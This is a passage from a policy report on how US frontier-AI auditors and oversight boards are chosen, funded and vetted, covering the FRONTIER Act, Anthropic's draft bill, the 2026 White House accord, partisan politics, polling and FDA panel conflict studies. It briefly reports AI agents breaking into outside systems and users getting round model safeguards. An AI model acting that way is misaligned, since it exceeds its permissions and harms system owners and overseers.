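Private auditing seems to avoid these problems because the auditor works for neither the government nor the developer. The most detailed federal proposal for it is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. An earlier draft built on Illinois's requirement for outside audits, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*.

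The July 2026 text from the U.S. House of Representatives would require "large" developers, those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, to undergo an annual audit of whether they had followed their own published safety frameworks. "Very large" developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) to assess whether their frameworks and safeguards were good enough.

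The annual auditor would not need a licence, but it would have to show competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on its findings. The report would have to name everyone who worked on the audit and describe any conflicts of interest.

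IVOs would get their licences from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint this official without Senate confirmation, and the bill sets no qualifications for the job. To grant a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant had demonstrated its independence from the AI industry and that every element of its plan was adequate. The plan would cover:

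- the tests and methods the applicant would use, and how it would keep them up to date
- how it would prescribe corrections and check that the developer had made them
- the technical qualifications of its staff
- any subcontractors

The bill requires applicants to describe their staff's qualifications without specifying which ones are enough. Expert panels on particular catastrophic risks would advise the Under Secretary on granting and revoking licences, but the bill doesn't specify who should sit on them. The argument over what makes someone an AI safety expert would start again when the Under Secretary writes the regulations, for which the bill allows 180 days.

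An IVO would also need more than technical knowledge. The bill defines an acceptable level of risk mitigation as one that makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO would have to decide, for example, whether faster drug discovery justifies a small chance that a model helps someone make a pathogen. Decisions of this kind are the main reason for appointing a mixed public board. Under the bill, a private firm would make the first judgement, relying on engineers whom the government had approved for their technical skill.

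Several provisions would make the auditors harder to influence. An IVO would report at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the company couldn't ask for changes before the government saw the findings. It would have a legal right to the developer's records, staff and systems. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

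The Under Secretary would be the main check on IVOs and could order a new assessment to check someone else's findings. An IVO could lose its licence for misleading the government, losing its independence or using obsolete methods. It could also lose its licence if a model it had verified proved too dangerous, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This would give auditors a reason to report doubts, which might partly offset their wish to please clients. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether IVOs were independent of the industry.

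A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except where its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. Accounting firms can face ruinous claims from investors who relied on a bad audit, which gives them one reason to do the work properly. The sponsors may have worried that no insurer would cover an IVO against a catastrophe, and that hardly any firms would apply for a licence without insurance. That concern is fair, but a cap on damages would have addressed it while keeping some of the legal pressure on IVOs to work carefully.

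Developers would have to hire an IVO within a year of the Under Secretary licensing the first one able to take on work. The bill sets a deadline for writing the licensing rules but not for granting a licence, so an administration that disliked the idea could prevent the duty from ever taking effect by rejecting every applicant.

### Anthropic's draft and the White House accord

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. The bill would require outside evaluators, who would not need a licence, to assess developers for catastrophic risk. These evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could not set standards for them, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that auditors would compete to offer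 "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model, and the court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluator. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, pointed out that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. A developer that picked an undemanding evaluator would therefore also weaken any future case against its own models.

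The draft was weaker than Anthropic's public position. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls on governments and industry to develop qualified evaluators by setting standards for them and ensuring they have funding and access. Anthony Cimino, who runs the company's federal affairs team, told critics that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted in a law. He said a revision would make clearer that states could keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators. Stanciuc (2026) also reported the planned revision in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

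Anthropic could argue against federal licensing on the grounds that whoever licenses auditors has a lot of power over the companies those auditors inspect. The Commerce Department had briefly put export controls on Anthropic's newest models that June, and a Commerce Secretary could license only hostile auditors to settle a grudge, or only lenient ones to help friends in the industry. Congress could deal with that danger by writing the main tests of independence and competence into the law, so that an auditor who met them could sue for a licence. Letting auditors certify themselves also protects companies from a vindictive government, but it leaves the public unprotected from careless auditors.

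The White House accord of 29 September 2026 involves even less vetting. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives their reports. None of this is legally binding. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

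In December the six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The hiring deadline therefore falls a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditor is supposed to check. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

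The companies will also "aim" to convene the board committee by the end of January. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the obvious candidate for this role. If OpenAI chooses it, Christiano, who advises the government, will help oversee the company's compliance with its accord with that government.

| Scheme | Who would hire an auditor | Who vets the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | Large developers, by law | The developer, under a legal test of competence |
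| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | Very large developers, by law | The Under Secretary of Commerce |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Frontier developers, by law | The auditor certifies itself |
| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | The company |
| California's SB 813 | Any developer that chooses to | A state agency, once it has written criteria |

### Who pays the auditor

In all five schemes the developer chooses its own auditor and normally pays it. This is a particular problem in frontier AI because there are so few customers. Probably fewer than ten American companies would count as very large developers under the FRONTIER Act. If eight of them divided their business equally among four IVOs, each IVO would have two clients, and losing one would halve its income from this work. An auditor in that position could meet every formal test of independence and still be afraid to write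 a harsh report.

The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private firms to measure their pollution. About half of the 473 factories in the experiment continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. The randomly assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

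The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the central fund. A chimney reading is also easier to recheck than a judgement that a company's safety framework is adequate. Still, Congress could copy most of the design. The FRONTIER Act already charges developers a fee to cover registration costs, and a larger fee could pay for IVOs that the Under Secretary assigns. Assigning them at random from a list of qualified firms would make it harder for an official to favour or punish a particular company.

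Charitable funding is currently the main alternative. METR, the evaluator from which the FTC wants information, has said it doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to models. The FRONTIER Act would require an IVO to report all its funding sources, but the bill's test is independence from "the artificial intelligence industry". A non-profit funded by Coefficient Giving would probably pass, despite Dustin Moskovitz's early investment in Anthropic. The Under Secretary could close that gap by asking where an auditor's donors have invested.

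Auditors can depend on AI companies for access as well as money. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues for licensing private verifiers partly because the strongest independent work comes from small groups, such as METR and Apollo Research, that depend on whatever access they can negotiate. Anthropic is now giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. This probably helps METR find things that outsiders would miss, but a company can withdraw voluntary access after an unwelcome report. The FRONTIER Act's legal right of access would remove that threat.

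### Meta's Oversight Board and its advice

Meta has spent years paying experts to criticise it. The Oversight Board (2026) says its 20 experts make binding decisions on individual posts and give policy advice to which Meta must respond. Meta chose the first four co-chairs, who then worked with the company to select the other early members. Meta pays for the board through a trust, so managers who dislike a ruling can't stop a member's salary.

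On 1 October 2026, two days after the White House accord, the Oversight Board addressed AI developers in an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). The board has relevant experience, but it also stands to gain, because it would like to provide the kind of oversight it recommends. AInauten's *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet*, a summary of an Engadget report, says the board has long wanted to work with other companies and that some AI companies have privately shown interest. Meta's investment in the board was shrinking at the time, and Meta had so far declined to let it formalise such work.

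Supporters of the model stress openness. Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* argues that an oversight body should publish its decisions, its reasoning and the company's response, because this creates precedents and shows that the company hasn't captured the body. AI auditors could easily do the same, leaving out details that would help an attacker. A wider proposal in Just Security would add civil-society watchdogs, academic laboratories and councils of users alongside such boards, all independent of governments and companies. It concedes that the Oversight Board's origin in Meta is a flaw, but does not explain in the same passage who would pay for the alternatives.

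Meta changed its fact-checking and moderation policies without consulting its Oversight Board, despite the board's openness and the trust that protected its members' pay. Meta did not have to overturn any of the board's rulings to make its most important decision. According to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest*, a coalition of more than 250 rights advocates, fact-checkers and others then urged the members to resign, saying that Meta had "abandoned any pretense of oversight". AI companies could likewise bypass the auditors they hire under the White House accord, because the voluntary agreement leaves each company free to decide which models and records its auditor sees.

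## How political factions shaped the public image of AI safety

Ethics rules deal with shares, salaries and former employers, but a nominee can also lose a post because of the faction people associate them with. Collin Burns apparently lost the top job at the federal testing centre this way, and NIST staff reportedly objected to Paul Christiano on similar grounds. Until about 2022, hardly anyone outside the field had an opinion of AI safety researchers. Since then, critics who mostly disagreed with one another have called them left-wing activists, a cult, enemies of start-ups and a front for big AI companies.

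### The congressional fellows of 2023

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, the main effective altruism funder, was paying for AI staff in Congress. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the investigation for Fortune, reported more than a dozen fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that recruits people with technical knowledge and places them in government, arranged the fellowships. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Horizon started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy and got $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, another organisation that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna run.

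Critics said the fellows were steering Congress towards extinction scenarios and licences for advanced models, and that licensing would suit the biggest developers. Deborah Raji, a computer scientist who studies how to audit AI systems, argued that only some companies could cope with a licensing regime. "It concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further," she said. The New American, a right-wing magazine, repeated the quotation. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that Horizon was a separate organisation whose founders had worked as Open Philanthropy's consultants only until they could set up a legal entity and pay the fellows themselves. He also denied that the funder had a say in choosing, training or placing fellows.

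The evidence for the funding is good. Lazzaro's word "covertly" goes too far, because Horizon had publicly announced that its 2023 fellows were starting work in Congress and the agencies. The evidence for influence is weaker, since critics mostly inferred it from where the fellows worked. A fellow can put extinction risk into a senator's briefing, but the senator picked the fellow and can ignore the briefing. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in congressional offices since 1973 with little complaint. Horizon was unusual in relying so heavily on one donor, who had a strong view of the subject and an early investment in Anthropic.

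A week after Politico's story, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reported that several well-funded AI policy groups, most with links to EA, had appeared in the capital within months. Some wanted to limit the development of advanced models.

Raji's complaint treated the EA network as an ally of large companies. When the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, retold the Politico story, it began by calling Open Philanthropy "left-wing billionaire-backed". The label has some basis, because Moskovitz has given large sums to Democratic campaigns. But the outlet used the same facts to turn an accusation about corporate power into one about party politics.

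### Investors and the campaign against SB 1047

Technology investors made their own version of the corporate-power charge. In a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen borrowed the economists' phrase "Baptists and bootleggers". During Prohibition, Baptists wanted to ban alcohol for moral reasons and bootleggers made money from the ban. Andreessen cast people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists, and executives who would profit from regulation as the bootleggers. He also described people worried about AI as a cult. That October he published a manifesto that grouped "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" among the ideas holding technology back, despite the long quarrel between safety and ethics researchers. Investors and their followers online popularised the labels "doomer" and "decel" (for decelerationist).

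In 2024 the investment firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator campaigned against SB 1047. Their most alarming claim, that the bill could send developers to prison if a model caused harm they had failed to foresee, was misleading. Senator Wiener replied in an open letter that the bill's perjury clause applied only to developers who deliberately lied to the state, and he removed the clause in August. Start-ups had a better argument about open models. The bill didn't cover companies that trained small models, but many of them built products on Meta's large free models and would have suffered if Meta had stopped releasing those for fear of liability.

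Elon Musk supported the bill, while Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress opposed it, so the two sides did not divide by party. Nationally, though, AI was already becoming a partisan issue. In July 2024 Andreessen and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, endorsed Trump, and the Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI on the grounds that it imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. The order covered both testing AI for weapons risks and preventing discrimination, and the platform did not distinguish between them.

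### From Vance's Paris speech to the "woke AI" order

Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris on 11 February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". He also made a version of the bootlegger argument, saying that when a huge incumbent asks for safety rules, officials should check whether the rules would help the public or the incumbent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a missed opportunity because governments had paid too little attention to the risks. Three days after the speech, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or free speech.

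On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out. The order cites a case from early 2024, when Google's Gemini produced pictures of popes and America's founders with the wrong race or sex. Google apologised and stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. Critics replied that an official who decides which answers count as neutral could use federal contracts to impose a different ideology.

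That dispute is unrelated to pathogens or loss of control. On the same day, the White House published an AI Action Plan that directed the federal testing centre to look for national-security risks in frontier models and proposed research into interpreting and controlling AI. So the administration dropped the word "safety" and the civil-rights part of the agenda but kept much of what catastrophic-risk researchers wanted. A researcher who tested models for weapons risks could still find a federal role, as long as nobody associated her with the wrong faction.

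### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of belonging to it. He was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, according to *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025). Clark wrote that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. He also called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", in a passage quoted by 404 Media.

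Sacks wrote in reply on 14 October that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was mainly to blame for a "state regulatory frenzy" that hurt start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). A week later Amodei published a longer reply in which he aligned himself with Vance (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). He also answered the "woke" label by citing a study from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, that found less political bias in an Anthropic model than in most of its rivals. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman also defended the company,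 but because he is a prominent Democratic donor, his praise probably did little to help it with the White House.

Sacks was right that Anthropic lobbied for state rules. It had endorsed SB 53, which Newsom signed two weeks before the exchange. But the law is a poor example of regulatory capture, because its heaviest duties apply to Anthropic and to almost no start-ups. A milder version of the charge is more plausible. Large companies can afford compliance staff, so rules they help write may suit them better than rules others write.

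Sacks offered no direct evidence that the fear was insincere. Amodei co-wrote a well-known paper on accidents in AI systems in 2016, when he worked at Google and Anthropic didn't exist. A sincere person can still profit from his beliefs, so it is useful to check whom a company's proposal would bind and how much it would burden them. Sacks has since left his White House post. In August 2026 he repeated the charge on a podcast he co-hosts, according to Fortune (2026).

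### The administration's break with Anthropic

The quarrel became official policy on 27 February 2026, when Trump told most federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products immediately and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. He called the company "Leftwing nut jobs" (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). Anthropic, which had a contract with the Pentagon, had wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use and set a deadline, and Amodei had refused. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. The government normally applies that label to foreign adversaries, and it could stop military suppliers from working with Anthropic.

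Anthropic had Democratic connections, having hired several former Biden officials, including Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the federal testing centre. Its two conditions, however, were not especially left-wing. Sam Altman, the head of rival OpenAI, suggested that most of the field shared them, and Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, called them "reasonable". Senator Warner questioned whether analysis or politics was driving the decision. Trump's description seems to reflect the company's refusal more than its ideology.

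Trump's order covered Anthropic's technology and not its former employees, but it seems to have hurt their chances of federal appointment. The obvious example is Burns, who was removed two months after the order. Experience at Anthropic had become a liability even though it is among the best preparation for testing frontier models.

The administration still needed the company's knowledge. The export controls that took Anthropic's newest models offline that June began with a warning from Amazon that users might be able to get round the safeguards. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* reports that Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where co-founder Tom Brown went through the models' behaviour line by line with government specialists. The testing centre and the NSA rejected the company's early fixes, according to a US official. Outside security experts complained in an open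 letter that other leading models had the same weakness. That could mean politics made Anthropic's case worse, but officials had a technical reason to act, and nobody has shown that they ignored a similar warning about a competitor.

### Campaign money and the November 2026 elections

Both sides had meanwhile taken their argument into elections through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on a race if they don't coordinate with a candidate. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with backing from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Fortune (2025) reported that it planned to spend on friendly candidates of both parties. The group wants light regulation under a single federal law that overrides state laws. By April 2026, it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

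Its main opponent, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and also has an arm for each party. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's non-profit arm. Anthropic stipulated that the money could not go towards elections, according to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, while Amodei personally gave the super PAC network $1 million. The restriction probably limits election spending less than it appears to, because a gift that pays for a group's other work lets it raise money from other donors for campaigns.

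Gage used federal filings up to 6 November to compare what each camp spent for or against candidates for Congress. Industry groups had more money overall but spent less on these races, at $27.9 million, than Public First, its allies and a separate set of "AI populists", who together spent $44.4 million. The populists draw on teachers' unions, technology workers and Democratic donors, and object mainly to who controls AI. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a different tracker, which gives a total of $79 million across 68 seats.

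A large share of the spending went to one Manhattan House primary. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law, was one of the candidates. The industry-backed group Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

In November, Leading the Future lost the three competitive races that Gage counts, including a Senate race in South Carolina where it had spent $4.8 million. Public First's Democratic candidates won, including Wiener, but most of its Republican candidates lost. All ten candidates that two populist groups opposed lost, but nine were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Gage warns that it is hard to separate the effect of the money from that of the national swing to Democrats.

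Analysts disagree about how much AI mattered to voters. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published in the newsletter Transformer, Hashim (2026) concluded that it did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the Democrats' success partly to their use of anxiety about AI and technology. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in a survey before the summer, according to Fortune (2026). Hashim's reading fits the two results better, because the exit poll probably overstates AI's importance. People asked about a single issue tend to say it matters, and the question included data centres, which voters associate with electricity bills.

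The election will still affect who oversees AI. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) reports that Democrats won at least 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats. The law firm expects them to hold hearings on the testing centre and ask how changes in leadership and staff have affected its capacity and independence. Hashim expects a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act in early 2027, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models, but it would need Trump's signature.

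The results are more awkward for the field's image. Public First wanted to make safety a cause for both parties, but most of the winners it backed were Democrats. Transformer reported that Public First also hid its support for a Colorado Democrat behind a Latino-focused PAC (its newsletter *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* summarises the story). Secret spending gives opponents a better reason for suspicion than the congressional fellowships did.

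### Alliances that cross party lines

Safety campaigners have had more success with both parties outside elections. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, Max Tegmark's campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything) until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser.

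*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* followed in March 2026, with the broader aim of keeping people in charge of AI. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* reported that Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck endorsed it alongside unions and progressive groups. On 16 September 2026, a smaller group of organisations wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding government standards, compulsory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026).

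This table gives examples from the 42 organisations whose logos appear on *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) and the 20 that signed the letter:

| Kind of group | Declaration, March 2026 | Senate letter, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | AFL-CIO Tech Institute, American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA | None |
| Religious | Congress of Christian Leaders, G20 Interfaith Forum Association | None |
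| Family and children | Institute for Family Studies, Parents RISE! | Institute for Family Studies, Common Sense Media |
| Catastrophic risk | Future of Life Institute, ControlAI, Pause AI | Future of Life Institute, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, FAR.AI |
| Consumer and democracy | Public Citizen, Common Cause | Public Citizen, Common Cause, Consumer Reports |
| Civil rights | UltraViolet, a women's-rights group | None |

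The large civil-rights organisations appear on neither list, including three whose leaders held civil-rights and civil-liberties seats on the 2024 Homeland Security board (the Leadership Conference, the Lawyers' Committee and the Center for Democracy & Technology). Part of the reason may be that the September letter concentrates on catastrophic risk and includes no call for protection against discrimination.

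Unions have put more effort into their own demands. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) is a letter that the institute, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and others led, about AI systems that threaten workers' rights or expose workers to discrimination. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk, added its name after the letter had gone to Congress. No union signed the September letter on catastrophic risk.

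Even groups that sign together do so for different reasons. In a statement the Future of Life Institute released, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies said that Silicon Valley and the government were pursuing a "transhumanist project to supplant the human person". A teachers' union is more likely to worry about jobs and classrooms. Pause AI wants development to stop, which the September letter doesn't request. In *AI populism's safety problem*, Hashim describes primaries in North Carolina and California where safety advocates ended up opposing progressives who gave little weight to the risk of extinction. Hashim judges that the foundations of a lasting coalition "look shaky".

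In Congress, Hawley and Blumenthal used that summer's incidents of AI agents breaking into outside systems to press for a vote on their testing bill. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter that Solender (2026) obtained and reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was promoting a bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, that would require a human-operated "kill switch". Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, signalled that the House would not act before the election. Trump wrote on 14 September that AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX", two weeks before he signed the safety accord with AI companies.

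These alliances show that a person who calls for AI regulation isn't necessarily on the left. They have done much less to settle who should regulate. The September letter calls for government standards but doesn't propose who in government would write them, and a board that satisfied Toscano might not satisfy the AFL-CIO.

### What voters of each party think

"Left-wing" is a partly accurate description of the field's donors and the candidates its money helped elect, but it is wrong as a description of who worries about AI. In June 2025, half of Republicans and 51% of Democrats told Pew Research Center that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. The parties differ widely when asked whom they trust. The Washington Times (2026) reports Pew's figures by party on trust in the US to regulate AI, along with an Axios-Harris poll on jobs. Fox News (2026) asked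 about working with other countries, and Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters on specific rules.

| Opinion | Republicans | Democrats | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | 50% | 51% | Pew Research Center |
| Developers should not build AI until they can control it | 83% | 84% | Tech.co |
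| The law should require safety tests before release | 72% | 72% | Tech.co |
| AI will hurt my career opportunities or pay | 32% | 40% | The Washington Times |
| The US should coordinate AI rules with other countries | About 40% | About 60% | Fox News |
| I have some or a lot of trust in the US to regulate AI | 54% | 36% | The Washington Times |

The Tech.co results need caution because few people will tell a pollster that they oppose controllable AI. The same applies to a Future of Life Institute poll in which more than eight in ten voters supported human oversight. But pollsters that don't campaign on AI have found similar majorities. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in September 2026, 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies and 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. They worried much more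 about people using AI to harm others, which is closer to national-security officials' fears than to fears of losing control of AI.

Support for regulating AI also grew among local Republican officials before the national parties took up the subject. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compared surveys from 2022 and 2023, before and after ChatGPT's first months. Agreement that government should regulate AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats.

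Trust in the government's ability to regulate AI seems to depend on who is president. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that by February 2026 Democrats had become more sceptical of that ability than Republicans, a reversal of the earlier pattern. The parties also differ over what to give up for safety. In a Politico poll from September 2026, 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they split over whether to slow down and risk falling behind other countries. Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026) reports that Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead over China. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found that Democrats had a significant advantage on the issue, which gives Republican politicians a reason to treat it as partisan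 even if their voters don't.

Polls can't show whether labels such as "doomer" change anyone's mind, and the nearest experiments tested messages instead. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported that people who read headlines about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias. This is evidence against the claim that extinction warnings distract the public from present harms, at least over the few minutes of an online survey.

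Research on other subjects suggests that people's response to a message depends a good deal on who it comes from. In a 2003 paper, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed students welfare policies that he attributed to one party or the other. They tended to support whichever policy their own party seemed to favour, even when its content clashed with their usual views, and most didn't think the party had influenced them. If people respond to claims about AI in the same way, Trump's description of Anthropic could make Republicans doubt a finding they would otherwise accept. Nobody seems to have tested this directly. A cheap experiment could show voters the same warning about a model and vary only whether it is attributed to a NIST engineer, a researcher with EA funding or a former Anthropic employee.

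## Whether membership changes decisions: evidence from other fields

Nobody can yet measure how the membership of an AI board affects its decisions. SB 1047's board never formed, the Homeland Security board lasted about nine months, and the EU's scientific panel is six months old. Researchers have measured the effect in other fields, most thoroughly for the panels that advise the US government on medicines.

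### Members with financial ties to drug companies

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks panels of outside experts to vote on questions such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The votes are public and members declare their financial ties, so researchers can check whether members' votes are related to their ties.

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined all 221 meetings of the FDA's drug panels from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of them, at least one voter declared a tie to a company that the meeting could affect. For the 76 meetings with a clear yes-or-no vote on a particular drug, the researchers recounted the votes without the members who had ties to the drug's maker or a competitor. Excluding these members made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at 8, but did not reverse any of the results.

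Individual members with any tie were slightly more likely (10%) to vote for the drug than colleagues at the same meeting who had none. The paper's discussion section wrongly describes this as a 10% greater chance that the whole meeting would favour the drug. The result for ties to the drug's own maker was inconclusive because only 11 meetings were suitable for the comparison.

Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA over disclosure. He thought the bias was serious enough to justify keeping members with large conflicts off the panels. The FDA's supporters took the same study as proof that the agency's conflict rules worked, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed*.

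Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, used far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. She separated members with ties only to the sponsor (the company seeking approval) from members who also had ties to its competitors. The last column of this table converts her odds ratios into percentages, assuming a member without ties is equally likely to vote either way.

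| Member's ties | Odds of voting for the sponsor, relative to a member with no ties | Chance of voting for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 (may be due to chance) | 54% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 60% |
| Served on advisory boards for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 83% |

The two studies are compatible because a bias in individual votes seldom changes a panel's result. A typical meeting in Lurie's study had about 13 voters. If three had ties only to the sponsor, and each was ten percentage points more likely to vote yes, the sponsor would gain 0.3 votes on average. A gain that small changes the result only when a panel is almost evenly split, and 34 of Lurie's 76 votes were unanimous. Lurie's inconclusive result for ties to the drug's maker also does not rule out an effect as large as the one Pham-Kanter found.

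Occasionally a panel is split and many of its members have ties to the companies affected. In 2005, just after the period Lurie studied, the FDA asked a panel about three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors. Members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the panel would have recommended taking two of the three off the market.

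Neither study shows that money changed anyone's mind, since companies may hire experts who already think well of their products. The cause matters less to someone appointing a board member than to a scientist, because these experts tend to vote the same way in either case.

The bias could well be larger on an AI board. SB 1047's board had nine seats, so one biased member could decide a 5–4 vote. Few companies develop frontier AI, and an engineer who has worked for one may hold shares only in that company. Ties to several companies wouldn't reduce the bias much either. A drug panel judges one company's product, so a member who also has ties to its rivals has mixed motives, but rival AI developers all want to avoid costly standards.

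Drug panels also have clinical trials to discuss, so members who disagree about a drug can still look at the same death rates. A member who has to judge how likely an AI system is to escape human control has much less data to test her prior opinion against. It seems reasonable to expect financial ties to have more influence on AI boards, but nobody has measured this, and Pham-Kanter's figures can't be used as estimates for them.

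Her results can still help decide which ties to exclude first. A legislature that can't find enough experts without any ties could start by barring people who advise a single developer. Lurie's team thought panels could largely avoid conflicts, because 7 of the 16 drug panels kept the share of conflicted voters at or below 20%. But medicine has teaching hospitals full of specialists who have never worked for a drug company, and frontier AI has no equivalent.

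### Whether agencies follow their panels

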